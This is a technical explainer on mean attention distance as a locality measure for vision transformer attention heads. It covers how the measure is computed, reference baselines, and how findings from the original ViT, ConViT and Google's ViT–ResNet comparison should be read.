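# Mean attention distance as a measure of locality in vision transformer heads

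## What mean attention distance is and how it is computed

Mean attention distance is the average distance across an image from which an attention head draws information. Attention heads are small units in a vision transformer, a neural network that processes images, and each transformer has many of them. Researchers call a head "local" when its mean attention distance is small, meaning that it draws mostly on the surroundings of each spot in the image, and "global" when the distance is large. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced both the vision transformer and this measurement in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. More recently, *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video models, ranks all the heads of a model by their mean attention distance.

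Convolutional neural networks, the older standard design for images, are built so that each early layer combines only neighbouring points, while a vision transformer lets any part of the image draw on any other part from the first layer on. Whether a given transformer head works locally therefore depends on what it learned in training, and researchers have to measure distance to find out.

### From an image to tokens

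A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. With the common image size of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, this gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 values (16 times 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel). The model puts these values in one list and multiplies it by a matrix learned in training. The result is the patch token, the vector that represents that patch inside the model.

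Attention by itself does not account for order, so the model needs another source of information about each patch's position. The original design starts by adding a learned position vector to each patch token. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) explains that many recent models instead rotate certain vectors inside every attention layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. Mean attention distance applies to both kinds of model because it uses only the patches' grid positions and the attention weights.

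Most vision transformers also have a class token, an extra token with no place in the image, so a 224-pixel image usually enters the model as 197 tokens. The original design classifies the image from the final state of the class token.

### What an attention head does

The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own learned rule for how tokens draw information from one another. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 144, and their "Large" model has 24 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 384.

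For every token, a head computes three short vectors called the query, the key and the value. It gets each of them by multiplying the token by a learned matrix. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how strongly the first draws on the second. The head takes their dot product (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, which is 64 in the Base model. It then turns these scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

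$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{w})}{\sum_{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{w})}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, $w$ is the dimension of these vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens. The weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. Each token's weights are positive and sum to 1. When token $i$ is a patch, it is called the query patch.

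The value vectors carry the information that moves between tokens. The head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's attention weight and adds up the results. The layer then combines the outputs of all its heads and adds the result to the vector the token had before the layer, which the residual connection carries forward unchanged. After the attention step, a small network in each layer processes every token separately, so patches exchange information only through attention.

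### The formula and the algorithm

For one head, mean attention distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}^{(m)} \, d_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the number of images, $N$ is the number of patches, $A_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the attention weight from query patch $i$ to patch $j$ on image $m$, and $d_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between the centres of the two patches. The inner sum is an ordinary weighted average: it gives the distance at which one query patch finds its information on one image. The two outer sums average this over all query patches and all images. Value vectors and the residual connection do not appear in the formula.

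In *Mean attention distance*, Raghu (2022) published a short program for calculating the measure, and Roy Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) turned it into a tutorial in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*.

1. Build a table of distances between all pairs of patches. Two patches that are three rows and four columns apart, for example, are five patch widths apart, or 80 pixels. On the 14 by 14 grid the table has 196 rows and 196 columns, with zeros on the diagonal. It is the same for every head, layer and image.
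2. Run the model on an image and save the attention weights of every head. The Base model gives 144 tables of weights per image.
3. Remove the row and column of the class token, which has no position to measure from. Some researchers, among them Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, then rescale the remaining weights so that each row adds up to 1 again.
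4. Multiply each weight by the distance in the same cell of the distance table, and add up each row. This gives 196 distances, one per query patch.
5. Average the 196 distances to get one number for the head on this image.
6. Repeat for more images and average again. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used 5,000.

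A two-by-two grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide, is small enough to work through by hand. The centers of patches that share a side are 16 pixels apart, and the centers of patches that touch only at a corner are 22.6 pixels apart (16 times the square root of 2). The table below gives invented attention weights for one head on one image, with the class token removed.

| Query patch | Weight on top left | Weight on top right | Weight on bottom left | Weight on bottom right | Distance (pixels) |
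|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Top right | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10.3 |
| Bottom left | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.0 |
| Bottom right | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13.7 |

For the top left patch, the sum is 0.70 × 0 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.10 × 22.6, or 5.5 pixels. The other rows work the same way. The four distances average 11.3 pixels, which is the head's value on this image. If its value on a second image were 9.3 pixels, its mean attention distance over the two would be 10.3 pixels.

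The four query patches distribute their attention differently. The top left patch attends mostly to itself, the bottom left patch attends only to the patch above it, and the bottom right patch attends to all patches equally. The final average does not show these differences.

### Reference values on the usual grid

To help interpret distances in pixels, the table below gives the mean attention distance that a few simple attention patterns would produce on a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. These values follow from the formula and do not depend on any trained model.

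| Attention of every query patch | Mean attention distance (pixels) |
|---|---|
| All on itself | 0 |
| All on one patch directly beside, above or below it | 16 |
| Equal shares for itself and all patches that touch it | 16.7 |
| Half on itself, half spread equally over all patches | 58 |
| Spread equally over all patches | 116.5 |
| All on the corner patch farthest from it | 229 |

The most important entry is 116.5 pixels, the uniform baseline, which is the value for a head that attends equally to every patch. It is only about 52% of the 224-pixel image width because two points picked at random in a square are, on average, only about half a side length apart. In practice, then, a "global" head on this grid has a mean attention distance near 116 pixels rather than 224.

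A head exceeds the baseline only if it gives more weight to distant patches than to near ones. The upper limit is 229 pixels, for a head that always attends only to the farthest corner. This is slightly more than the image width because many of the distances are diagonal.

Small values are easier to interpret than large ones, because every other patch is at least 16 pixels from the query patch. If a head has a mean attention distance of 4 pixels and its weights over the patches add up to 1, on average at least three quarters of its attention must stay on the query patch. A value of 58 pixels is more ambiguous, because it could come from the half-and-half pattern in the table or from a head that attends to a ring of patches three to four patch widths away.

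#### The edge effect

The uniform baseline is an average over query patches whose own average distances differ widely. With equal attention to all patches, a patch in the corner of the grid has an average distance of 161 pixels, while one of the four patches next to the centre has an average of 86. This difference comes only from position, because the corner patch has the whole image on one side of it and the central patch has some of the image on every side.

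For local heads the effect is smaller and in the opposite direction. A head that gives equal attention to a patch and all the patches that touch it covers nine patches in the interior of the grid, with an average distance of 17.2 pixels. In a corner only four of those patches exist, and the average drops to 13.7. A map of distances by query patch will therefore vary from centre to edge even when the head follows the same rule everywhere. The single figure per head averages over this variation, and it can be fairly compared with the uniform baseline for the same grid because the baseline includes the same edges.

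#### Reading published numbers against the baseline

The study by Santiago Toledo and Martínez shows why the baseline matters. They trained a small vision transformer with 64 heads on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, under several training recipes. They divide all distances by the diagonal of the 8 by 8 patch grid, so that 1 is the distance between opposite corners. They note that a head with uniform attention would get an intermediate value but do not give the number, which works out to about 0.42.

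With a plain training recipe, their heads ranged from 0.316 to 0.588. Heads at the upper end were well above 0.42, so they favoured distant patches rather than just spreading their attention widely. With a recipe that included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and two other common additions, the range was 0.008 to 0.482. Neighbouring patches on this grid are about 0.10 apart, so a head at 0.008 must keep roughly 92% or more of its attention on the query patch itself. Santiago Toledo and Martínez describe this head at one point as concentrating on "a few immediately adjacent patches", but all other patches together can receive at most about 8% of its attention.

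*Multiscale Vision Transformers* (2021) plots the mean attention distance of each layer in a standard vision transformer with random weights, and the values are roughly the same across layers. This is expected if untrained heads have little preference for near or far patches. Their attention need not be exactly uniform, however. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) shows attention maps from an untrained layer in which the shapes of the input image are easy to make out, so even a layer with random weights can attend more to some image content than to other content.

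### Names and plots

The measure has several names. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call it "attention distance" and compare it to the receptive field of a convolutional network, the area of the image that can affect one of its units. The comparison is loose, since a receptive field includes everything that can affect the unit, while attention distance is an average weighted by attention. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, write "average attention distance", and d'Ascoli and colleagues define the same quantity as "nonlocality". Papers also report it in pixels, patches or fractions of the image size, and the uniform baseline has to be in the same unit. On the 14 by 14 grid, for instance, the baseline is 7.3 patches.

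No fixed distance separates "local" from "global" heads. Riaz and Smeaton (2025), in *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation*, follow the typical practice of equating short distances with local information and long distances with global information without giving a cut-off, so readers have to decide whether a head with a mean attention distance of 70 pixels is local or global.

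Two kinds of plot are common. The first, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, puts layers on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical axis, with one dot for each head. A model with 16 heads per layer has a column of 16 dots above each layer. A tall column means the layer mixes local and global heads, and a tight cluster means its heads have similar distances. The plot also shows how distances change with depth. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul draw the same plot for a 12-head model and a single photograph of a toucan. They label the horizontal axis "Attention Head", although it shows layers.

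Raghu and colleagues used the second kind, which plots each layer as a line, with its heads sorted from the smallest distance to the largest. A layer with both local and global heads has a line that starts low and climbs, while a layer with only global heads has one that is high throughout. The format makes it easy to compare a few layers closely, and Raghu and colleagues show just the two lowest and two highest layers. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) also sorts the heads, but groups the layers into early, middle and late.

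In a sorted plot, a head's position on the horizontal axis is only its rank. The third head from the left in one layer has no particular connection to the third head in another, and when two models appear side by side, heads with the same rank may do quite different things. Santiago Toledo and Martínez also provide a grid of coloured cells, with one row per layer and one column per head, which is more useful for following individual heads.

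Some authors also average the heads of each layer into one value. Walmer and colleagues plot these averages next to the individual heads, and d'Ascoli and colleagues define a layer average as part of their measure. A layer average is convenient for following a model during training, but it can be far from the value of every head in the layer. If half the heads have a mean attention distance of 10 pixels and the other half 116, the layer average is 63.

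## The first measurements, in the original Vision Transformer and ConViT

A year before the vision transformer appeared, Vig and Belinkov (2019) made the same kind of measurement on text in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They ran GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. For each head, they calculated the average distance in tokens (words or parts of words) between a token and the ones it attends to, weighted by attention. The distance was greatest in the deepest layers, as they had expected, but it also varied widely between heads in the same layer. In the first layer, one head attended mostly to the current token, while another spread its attention about evenly over all the earlier ones.

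### The 2020 figure

The Vision Transformer starts with almost no built-in information about how an image is laid out. Before training, its position vectors don't encode rows and columns, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore measured attention distance to find out how much the trained model uses the first layer's ability to combine information from the whole image.

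"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" first examined the Vision Transformer's trained position vectors. Patches that are close together had similar vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. A head can therefore use these vectors to distinguish near patches from far ones. To find out whether heads do so, the paper plotted the mean attention distance of each head as a dot above its layer.

In the lower layers, mean attention distance varied widely between heads. Some heads attended only to small regions at or near the query patch, while others already had large distances. Local heads became rarer in higher layers, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

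Two of their descriptions go a little beyond what they measured. They write that distance increases with depth "for all heads", but each head belongs to a single layer, so this can only mean that the dots as a group move upward. They also conclude from the large distances of some heads in the lowest layers that these heads attend to most of the image. That is a natural reading, but a head that attends to a single faraway patch could have the same distance.

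Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured hybrid models, in which a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, processes the image before the transformer does. Strongly local attention was less pronounced in these models. They suggest that local heads in the plain transformer may serve the same function as early convolutional layers, which would make such heads less necessary after a ResNet.

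Their accuracy results fit this explanation. A small hybrid reached 84.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with less than half the training computation of a plain transformer that reached 84.2%. Among large models, a hybrid and a plain transformer both reached 87.1% with nearly the same computation, as one would expect if large transformers learn local processing for themselves. This evidence is indirect because Dosovitskiy and colleagues did not disable the local heads to see how the model would perform without them.

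Dosovitskiy and colleagues also do not say how they treated the class token. Vig and Belinkov had faced a similar problem with the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention on average and seemed to be a default target when nothing else was relevant. They excluded it and divided by the remaining attention. If Dosovitskiy and colleagues dropped the class token's weight without this correction, heads that attend to it heavily would look more local than they are.

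### The comparison with receptive fields

Dosovitskiy and colleagues call attention distance "analogous to receptive field size" in convolutional networks. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for that size. For a network with a single path from input to output, the width in pixels is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

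where $L$ is the number of layers, $k_l$ is the width of the window that layer $l$ combines, and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$ moves its window. The sum runs over all layers, so a receptive field builds up through the whole network, whereas mean attention distance describes a single step by a single head.

The receptive field can grow from layer to layer while the mean attention distance stays the same. If every layer of a convolutional network has a window three units wide and moves it one unit at a time, the receptive field is 3 units wide after one layer, 5 after two and 13 after six. The same growth occurs in a vision transformer if every head gives equal attention to its own patch and the patches that touch it. After six layers, information can come from a region 13 patches wide, nearly the full width of the 14 by 14 grid, but the mean attention distance is still 16.7 pixels in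 every layer.

The increase with depth that Dosovitskiy and colleagues found therefore means that individual heads in higher layers attend over longer distances, which is different from the growth of a receptive field. The closest equivalent in a convolutional network is the size of one layer's window, measured in pixels of the original image.

Softmax gives every patch a weight above zero, so every patch token depends on the whole image after the first layer. A strict receptive field would therefore not be informative for a vision transformer. Attention distance is more useful because it weights each patch's distance by the attention it receives, which separates heads that barely use distant patches from heads that rely on them.

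The difference also affects the hybrid models. According to Araujo, Norris and Sim, a standard ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels at its output, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. A token from such a network can therefore contain information from far outside its own square. A head that attends only to the query token would have a distance of zero and still pass on that information. Heads with equal distances in a hybrid and a plain transformer can therefore draw on differently sized parts of the image.

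Other methods follow information through several layers. For the attention maps in the same paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. In *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024) used gradients to find the pixels that affect each layer. They found that the residual connection keeps patch tokens strongly tied to their own place in the image.

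### Gated positional attention in ConViT

d'Ascoli and colleagues used the measure to study how locality develops during training. They had designed ConViT, a vision transformer that starts out working much like a convolutional network but can give up this behaviour as it learns. They compared it with DeiT, a version of the ordinary vision transformer with a training recipe that needs only ImageNet. Both models have 12 layers, and ConViT replaces the attention in the first ten with "gated positional self-attention".

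A head of this kind calculates two sets of attention weights and mixes them. One set depends on what the patches contain, as in an ordinary head, and the other depends only on where they are. With the starting values that d'Ascoli and colleagues chose, the mixture is equivalent to

$$A_{ij} = (1-g)\,\underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{w}}\right) + g\,\underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(-\alpha \lVert \delta_{ij} - \Delta \rVert^2\right)$$

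Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the offset from query patch $i$ to patch $j$, counted in patches. The positional weights are highest at the offset $\Delta$, such as one patch to the left, and fall off around it, faster when $\alpha$ is larger. The gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of attention that depends on position. Each head has its own gate, and training can change $g$, $\Delta$ and $\alpha$.

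The small ConViT has nine heads per layer. At the start, each head's positional attention is centered on a different patch in the three-by-three block around the query patch, so together the heads imitate a convolution with a window three patches wide. In the published code, which Hugging Face's *ConViT Model* copies, $\alpha$ starts at 1. Away from the edges of the image, this places about 32% of a head's positional attention on its central patch and 12% on each of the four patches beside it. The gate starts at 0.73, so 27% of the attention depends on content.

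d'Ascoli and colleagues explain nonlocality, their name for mean attention distance, as the number of patches between the query patch and the centre of attention. This is not quite what the formula gives. The middle one of the nine heads centres its positional attention on the query patch itself, yet the average distance of that attention is about 0.8 patches, because some of it goes to the neighbours on every side.

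The distance function in the published code works only when the number of tokens is a perfect square, such as the 196 patches without the class token. This is not a problem in ConViT's first ten layers, because the class token is added only after them. DeiT has a class token from the beginning, and d'Ascoli and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with it.

### How nonlocality changed during training

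d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the small versions of both models on ImageNet for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, and tracked the nonlocality of each layer on 1,024 images. They plot the results on a scale from 3 to 7 patches. Uniform attention on this grid would give a value of 7.3.

In DeiT, nonlocality fell in all 12 layers during the first few epochs. It then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose again in the upper ones. The trained model therefore had the general pattern that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had measured, with longer distances in higher layers. DeiT learned its local attention early in training, without any built-in preference for nearby patches. Huang and colleagues later found a similar change using gradients. The output of attention, measured without the residual connection added back in, depended on a much smaller part of the image after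 training than before training.

ConViT's gated layers, by contrast, started out local, and nonlocality rose in all of them during training, although it ended lower than in DeiT. It rose strongly in the first layer and the last ones, while the layers in between, especially the second, stayed more local.

The starting level of the ConViT curves shows how much a small share of wide attention can raise the average. If an untrained head's content-based attention is roughly uniform, a layer should start at a mean distance of about 3 patches. Positional attention contributes about 1 patch, and the 27% of attention that depends on content contributes the other 2 because its average distance is much larger.

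The gates help explain the rise. Their average fell in every gated layer and reached zero in layers 6 to 10, so those layers had almost stopped using the positional weights. In layers 1 to 5, some heads kept high gates. Mean attention distance alone could not have shown this reliance on position, since a head may attend to nearby patches because of where they are or because their content matches. Vig and Belinkov had distinguished the two cases in text by measuring how much a head's attention varies from sentence to sentence.

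In a further experiment, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained DeiT to imitate the answers of a convolutional network in addition to its usual training. Nonlocality again fell early on but recovered less afterwards, which suggests that the transformer picked up some of the convolutional network's locality.

In the other, they froze the attention of ConViT's first ten layers in its convolution-like starting state and trained the rest of the model. A slightly larger version of the small model reached 78.6% accuracy this way, compared with 79.1% for a DeiT of similar size. With only a tenth of the training images, the frozen model reached 54.3% and the DeiT 47.8%. When they froze the same layers in a random state instead, accuracy on the full data was 73.7%. Fixed local attention can therefore replace most of what DeiT learns in those layers, at least for classifying ImageNet photographs.

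### What the layer averages hide

Each nonlocality curve is an average over all the heads in a layer, six in the small DeiT and nine in the small ConViT. The published code gives a separate distance for every head, so d'Ascoli and colleagues could have shown the heads individually, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did.

This makes the early fall in DeiT harder to interpret. If a layer's average drops from 7.3 patches to 5.2, for example, all six heads may have become moderately more local, or two may have dropped to 1 patch while the other four stayed at 7.3. Only the second case would produce the mixture of very local and very wide heads that Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw in their lower layers.

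D'Ascoli and colleagues do report the gates for individual heads, and these can differ widely within one layer. In the second layer of the smallest ConViT, the four gates ended at 0.00, 0.09, 0.51 and 0.73, and their average of 0.33 does not describe any of the heads. The first two heads attended mainly according to content. The third had widened its positional attention, and the fourth was still highly local, with its gate at the starting value.

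Plots of individual heads could also help resolve an apparent disagreement between the two papers that the layer averages cannot settle. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that DeiT's attention maps look similar across heads and layers, whereas Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that attention distances vary greatly between heads in the lower layers. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the models differ in size and training, and the DeiT maps show only one query patch on each of a few images.

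## Google's 2021 comparison of Vision Transformers with convolutional networks

Raghu and colleagues, a Google team that included Dosovitskiy, used mean attention distance to explain a difference between vision transformers and ResNets. When they compared the two kinds of model layer by layer, the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of a transformer's, so the transformer seemed to need fewer layers to compute similar representations. One possible reason was that the transformer's early heads can attend to the whole image, so the team measured how far those heads attend.

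### The distance plots

The team measured three models, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, where the letters stand for Base, Large and Huge and the numbers give the patch width in pixels. The main versions were trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled images. The team's sorted plots, made with 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, show the two lowest and two highest layers of each model.

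In all three models, some heads in the two lowest layers had small mean attention distances and others had large ones, while every head in the two highest layers had a large distance. This agrees with the earlier plot by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, although models trained by other methods do not all show the same pattern. In ViT-L/16, the four plotted layers contain only 64 of the 384 heads, so the plots do not show where the local heads disappear.

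Patch size affects how the plots compare. On a 224-pixel image, the uniform baseline is between 115 and 117 pixels for all three models, so large distances are roughly comparable across them. Small distances are not comparable because the nearest other patch is 32 pixels away in ViT-B/32 and 14 pixels away in ViT-H/14. A head that always attends to the patch beside it would therefore look more than twice as local in the larger model.

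Raghu and colleagues found that ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 lacked local heads in their lowest layers when trained only on ImageNet, and performed much worse than when trained on a larger dataset. ViT-B/32 learned local heads and performed about equally well with either dataset. The researchers suggest that early local attention may be important for good performance, but the smaller dataset could have caused both the missing heads and the lower accuracy.

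### Comparing local and global heads with ResNet layers

Two heads could attend over different distances and still compute similar features. To test whether local and global heads compute different features, Raghu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) had proposed for comparing neural networks. CKA measures how similarly two parts of the same network or of different networks represent the same images.

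The neurons of a transformer and a ResNet have no natural one-to-one match, so CKA compares relations between images instead. For each layer, it starts with a table that has one row and one column per image. Each cell holds the dot product of the layer's values for two images, which is large when the layer represents them in a similar way. After both tables have been centred, so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

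$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab} L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L_{ab}^2}}$$

where $K_{ab}$ and $L_{ab}$ are the cells for images $a$ and $b$ in the two centred tables. A score of 1 means that the two layers relate the images to one another in the same way, apart from an overall scale, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. If each layer had a single neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons' values. Raghu and colleagues estimated the score from 10,240 images in batches of 1,024, and averaged 20 repetitions. The batch method comes from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) and avoids keeping the values for every image in memory at once.

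Google's researchers formed subsets of the heads in the transformer's first layer, from the most local to the most global, and compared each subset's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. The most local subsets were the most similar to the ResNet, and similarity fell steadily as a subset's mean attention distance rose.

Raghu and colleagues call this an "interventional test", but they compared different outputs of one trained network without changing the model. The result shows that distance and content are related across the heads of this layer. Attending to distant patches may not be the reason the global heads differ, since those heads also have their own query, key and value matrices. An intervention would block the distant patches in a global head, rescale its remaining weights and calculate CKA again. An ablation would test whether the model needs the head.

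Some of the trend is unsurprising. A first-layer head that attends only to the query patch outputs values computed from that patch alone, and early ResNet layers also work on small windows. A head that attends equally to all patches outputs an average over the image, which retains little local detail.

*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional and other layers. This is less of a problem for the head test because every comparison is between the same transformer layer and the same type of network. The downward trend is therefore more reliable than any single score.

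Noise is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA. A low score for the global heads could mean that they lack ResNet-like features, or that they mix such features with a lot of other information.

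### Receptive fields before and after the residual connection

Raghu and colleagues measured effective receptive fields to see which parts of the image affect a token after several layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017) define the effective receptive field as the region of the image whose pixels have a non-negligible effect on a given value in the network. They measure this effect with gradients, which show how much the value changes when a pixel changes slightly.

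The effective field can be much smaller than the full receptive field. For a stack of $n$ convolutional layers with equal weights in a window $k$ pixels wide, Luo and colleagues showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With 15 layers and windows three pixels wide, the full receptive field is 31 pixels across, but the standard deviation of the effective field is only about 3.2 pixels. Residual connections make the effective field smaller.

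Raghu and colleagues applied the gradient method to the centre position of each layer's output and averaged the results over 32 random images. The receptive fields in ResNets were small and grew gradually, while those in vision transformers were larger in the lower layers and became much wider about halfway up the network. The centre patch still had a far stronger effect in vision transformers than the rest of the image.

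They then measured ViT-B/32 again, this time before the residual connection added back each token's earlier vector. In the later attention layers, the centre patch no longer dominated, so the attention output drew on the whole image, as the large attention distances suggest. The complete token still depended heavily on its own patch. Huang and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about the residual connection. Mean attention distance leaves this connection out, so a head can have a large distance in a layer whose tokens remain mostly local.

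A simple model shows how large the effect can be. *LT2* (2026), a paper on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, treats each layer's output as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ comes from the token itself through the residual connection and the rest comes from attention. It gives 0.9 to 0.99 as typical values of $\alpha$ in trained transformers, though not specifically in vision models. The table applies this model to uniform attention on the 14 by 14 grid, where the mean attention distance is 116.5 pixels in every layer.

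| Residual share $\alpha$ | Layers | Share from the token's own patch | Average distance with the residual included (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 116.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90.1% | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 28.6% | 83.6 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 88.7% | 13.2 |

The calculation leaves out value vectors and the small network after attention (the MLP), but it still reproduces the main feature of the gradient maps. In the third row, the token draws on the whole image, but its own patch counts almost 80 times as much as any other.

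#### Later measurements

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, found the same strong centre in the final output of many vision transformers, including Base models with patches of 32, 16 and 8 pixels. Nearby patches also had more effect than distant ones, but this difference disappeared when they replaced a trained model's position information with random values. The preference for near patches thus depended on learned position information, whereas Raghu and colleagues had traced the dominance of the centre patch largely to the residual connection.

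Some of the models that Kim and colleagues studied add a learned number to each attention score that depends on the offset between the two patches. In most layers, these numbers were highest for nearby patches and fell off with distance roughly like a bell curve. The last two of the 12 layers had no such pattern, which fits the finding that heads in the highest layers have large mean attention distances. The final tokens still depended mainly on their own patches.

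Receptive fields also grow with depth in much smaller models. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers with four to six layers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that occur in the eye before birth. Receptive fields grew from layer to layer in the trained models but hardly at all in untrained ones. This suggests that the growth comes from training and doesn't require photographs or labels.

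*Vision-TTT* (2026) reports that DeiT's receptive field covers all the pixels, while *VisionHOPE* (2026) finds it concentrated around the centre. Both can be true if every pixel has some effect and the central ones have much more. *VisionHOPE* averages across 50,000 images, compared with the 32 that Raghu and colleagues used, but measures only the output of the second layer or block in each model. Its map of DeiT therefore gives little information about the higher layers, where Raghu and colleagues found wider fields.

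Some researchers still treat mean attention distance as a measure of the effective receptive field, as *DeciMamba* (2024) does, although the residual connection can make the two very different.

### How much each layer changes the tokens

Raghu and colleagues also measured the strength of the residual path directly. For each token, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert f(z) \rVert}$$

where $z$ is the vector on the residual path and $f(z)$ is the vector that attention or the MLP adds to it. A ratio of 4 means that the existing vector is four times as long as the addition. If the two are at right angles, the new vector points in nearly the same direction as the old one, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. At a ratio of 1, the cosine similarity is 0.71.

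In the lower layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the class token had high ratios and changed little, while the patch tokens changed more. About halfway up the network, this pattern reversed, with the patch tokens changing little and the class token changing a lot. ViT-B/32 behaved similarly, and most of the late changes to its class token came from the MLPs.

The large distances in the upper layers are less important than they may seem, because mean attention distance averages over query patches, and these tokens change least in the upper half of the model. The class token changes most there, but it has no position from which to measure a distance. However, the length of an added vector is only a rough guide to its importance, because a short vector can still change the model's answer.

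In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) kept the class token out of the first 11 layers of a ViT-B/16 and inserted a fixed vector for it before the last layer. The model still classified 78.6% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.2% normally, so most of its accuracy did not depend on having a class token in the earlier layers.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, switched off attention between patches and kept only the class token's attention to them. This removed all the attention that mean attention distance describes, but after further training the model still classified about 69% of images correctly. An ordinary ViT-B/16 scores around 84%, which suggests that attention between patches is useful, although the altered model might have done better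 if trained from scratch.

In their one intervention, Raghu and colleagues trained several vision transformers, each with the residual connections missing from one layer. Removing them from a middle layer lowered accuracy by 4%, and CKA showed little similarity between the layers below and above it. This supports their explanation that residual connections produce the strong similarity between lower and higher layers in ordinary vision transformers. The experiment does not test whether local or global attention is responsible for any particular feature.

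### Whether late patch tokens keep their location

A patch token that changes little in the upper layers should still contain information about its own place in the image. Raghu and colleagues tested this by calculating CKA between single tokens in the final layer and patches of the input image. Interior tokens were most similar to the patch at their own location, while edge tokens were also similar to other edge patches. In the final layer of a ResNet, similarity depended much less on location.

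Raghu and colleagues also trained transformers that have no class token and classify the average of all patch tokens. In the later layers of these models, tokens were less closely tied to their locations than in models with a class token. The team then trained a simple classifier on each token to predict the image's category, using ten labelled images per category. These classifiers were more accurate on late tokens from the models without a class token. In the standard ViT-B/32, classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly, even in the top layers.

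Rathjens and colleagues found further evidence that tokens retain their spatial location. They replaced 20% of a vision transformer's patch tokens with noise before the first transformer layer, then reconstructed the image from the final tokens using a second network trained for that purpose. The noise remained visible in the corresponding patches, and the other patches looked unaffected. This is a stronger test than comparing tokens by CKA because it changes the transformer's input and follows the effect through every layer. However, they published only a few example images.

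Ghiasi and colleagues agree that patch tokens preserve location through most of the network, but argue that the last layer mixes them until they contain roughly the same information. They applied a ViT-B/16's classifier to each final patch token instead of the usual class token. Accuracy averaged 75.8% across patch positions and reached 80.2% at the best one. They present this result as contradicting Raghu and colleagues.

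The two results conflict on how much category information a late patch token contains, but they come from different models and classifiers. They conflict less on location, because a classifier can identify a shopping cart from either of two tokens even if those tokens contain different information about their own patches. High accuracy from every token therefore does not show that the last layer has erased location, and the noise experiment suggests that at least some models keep it.

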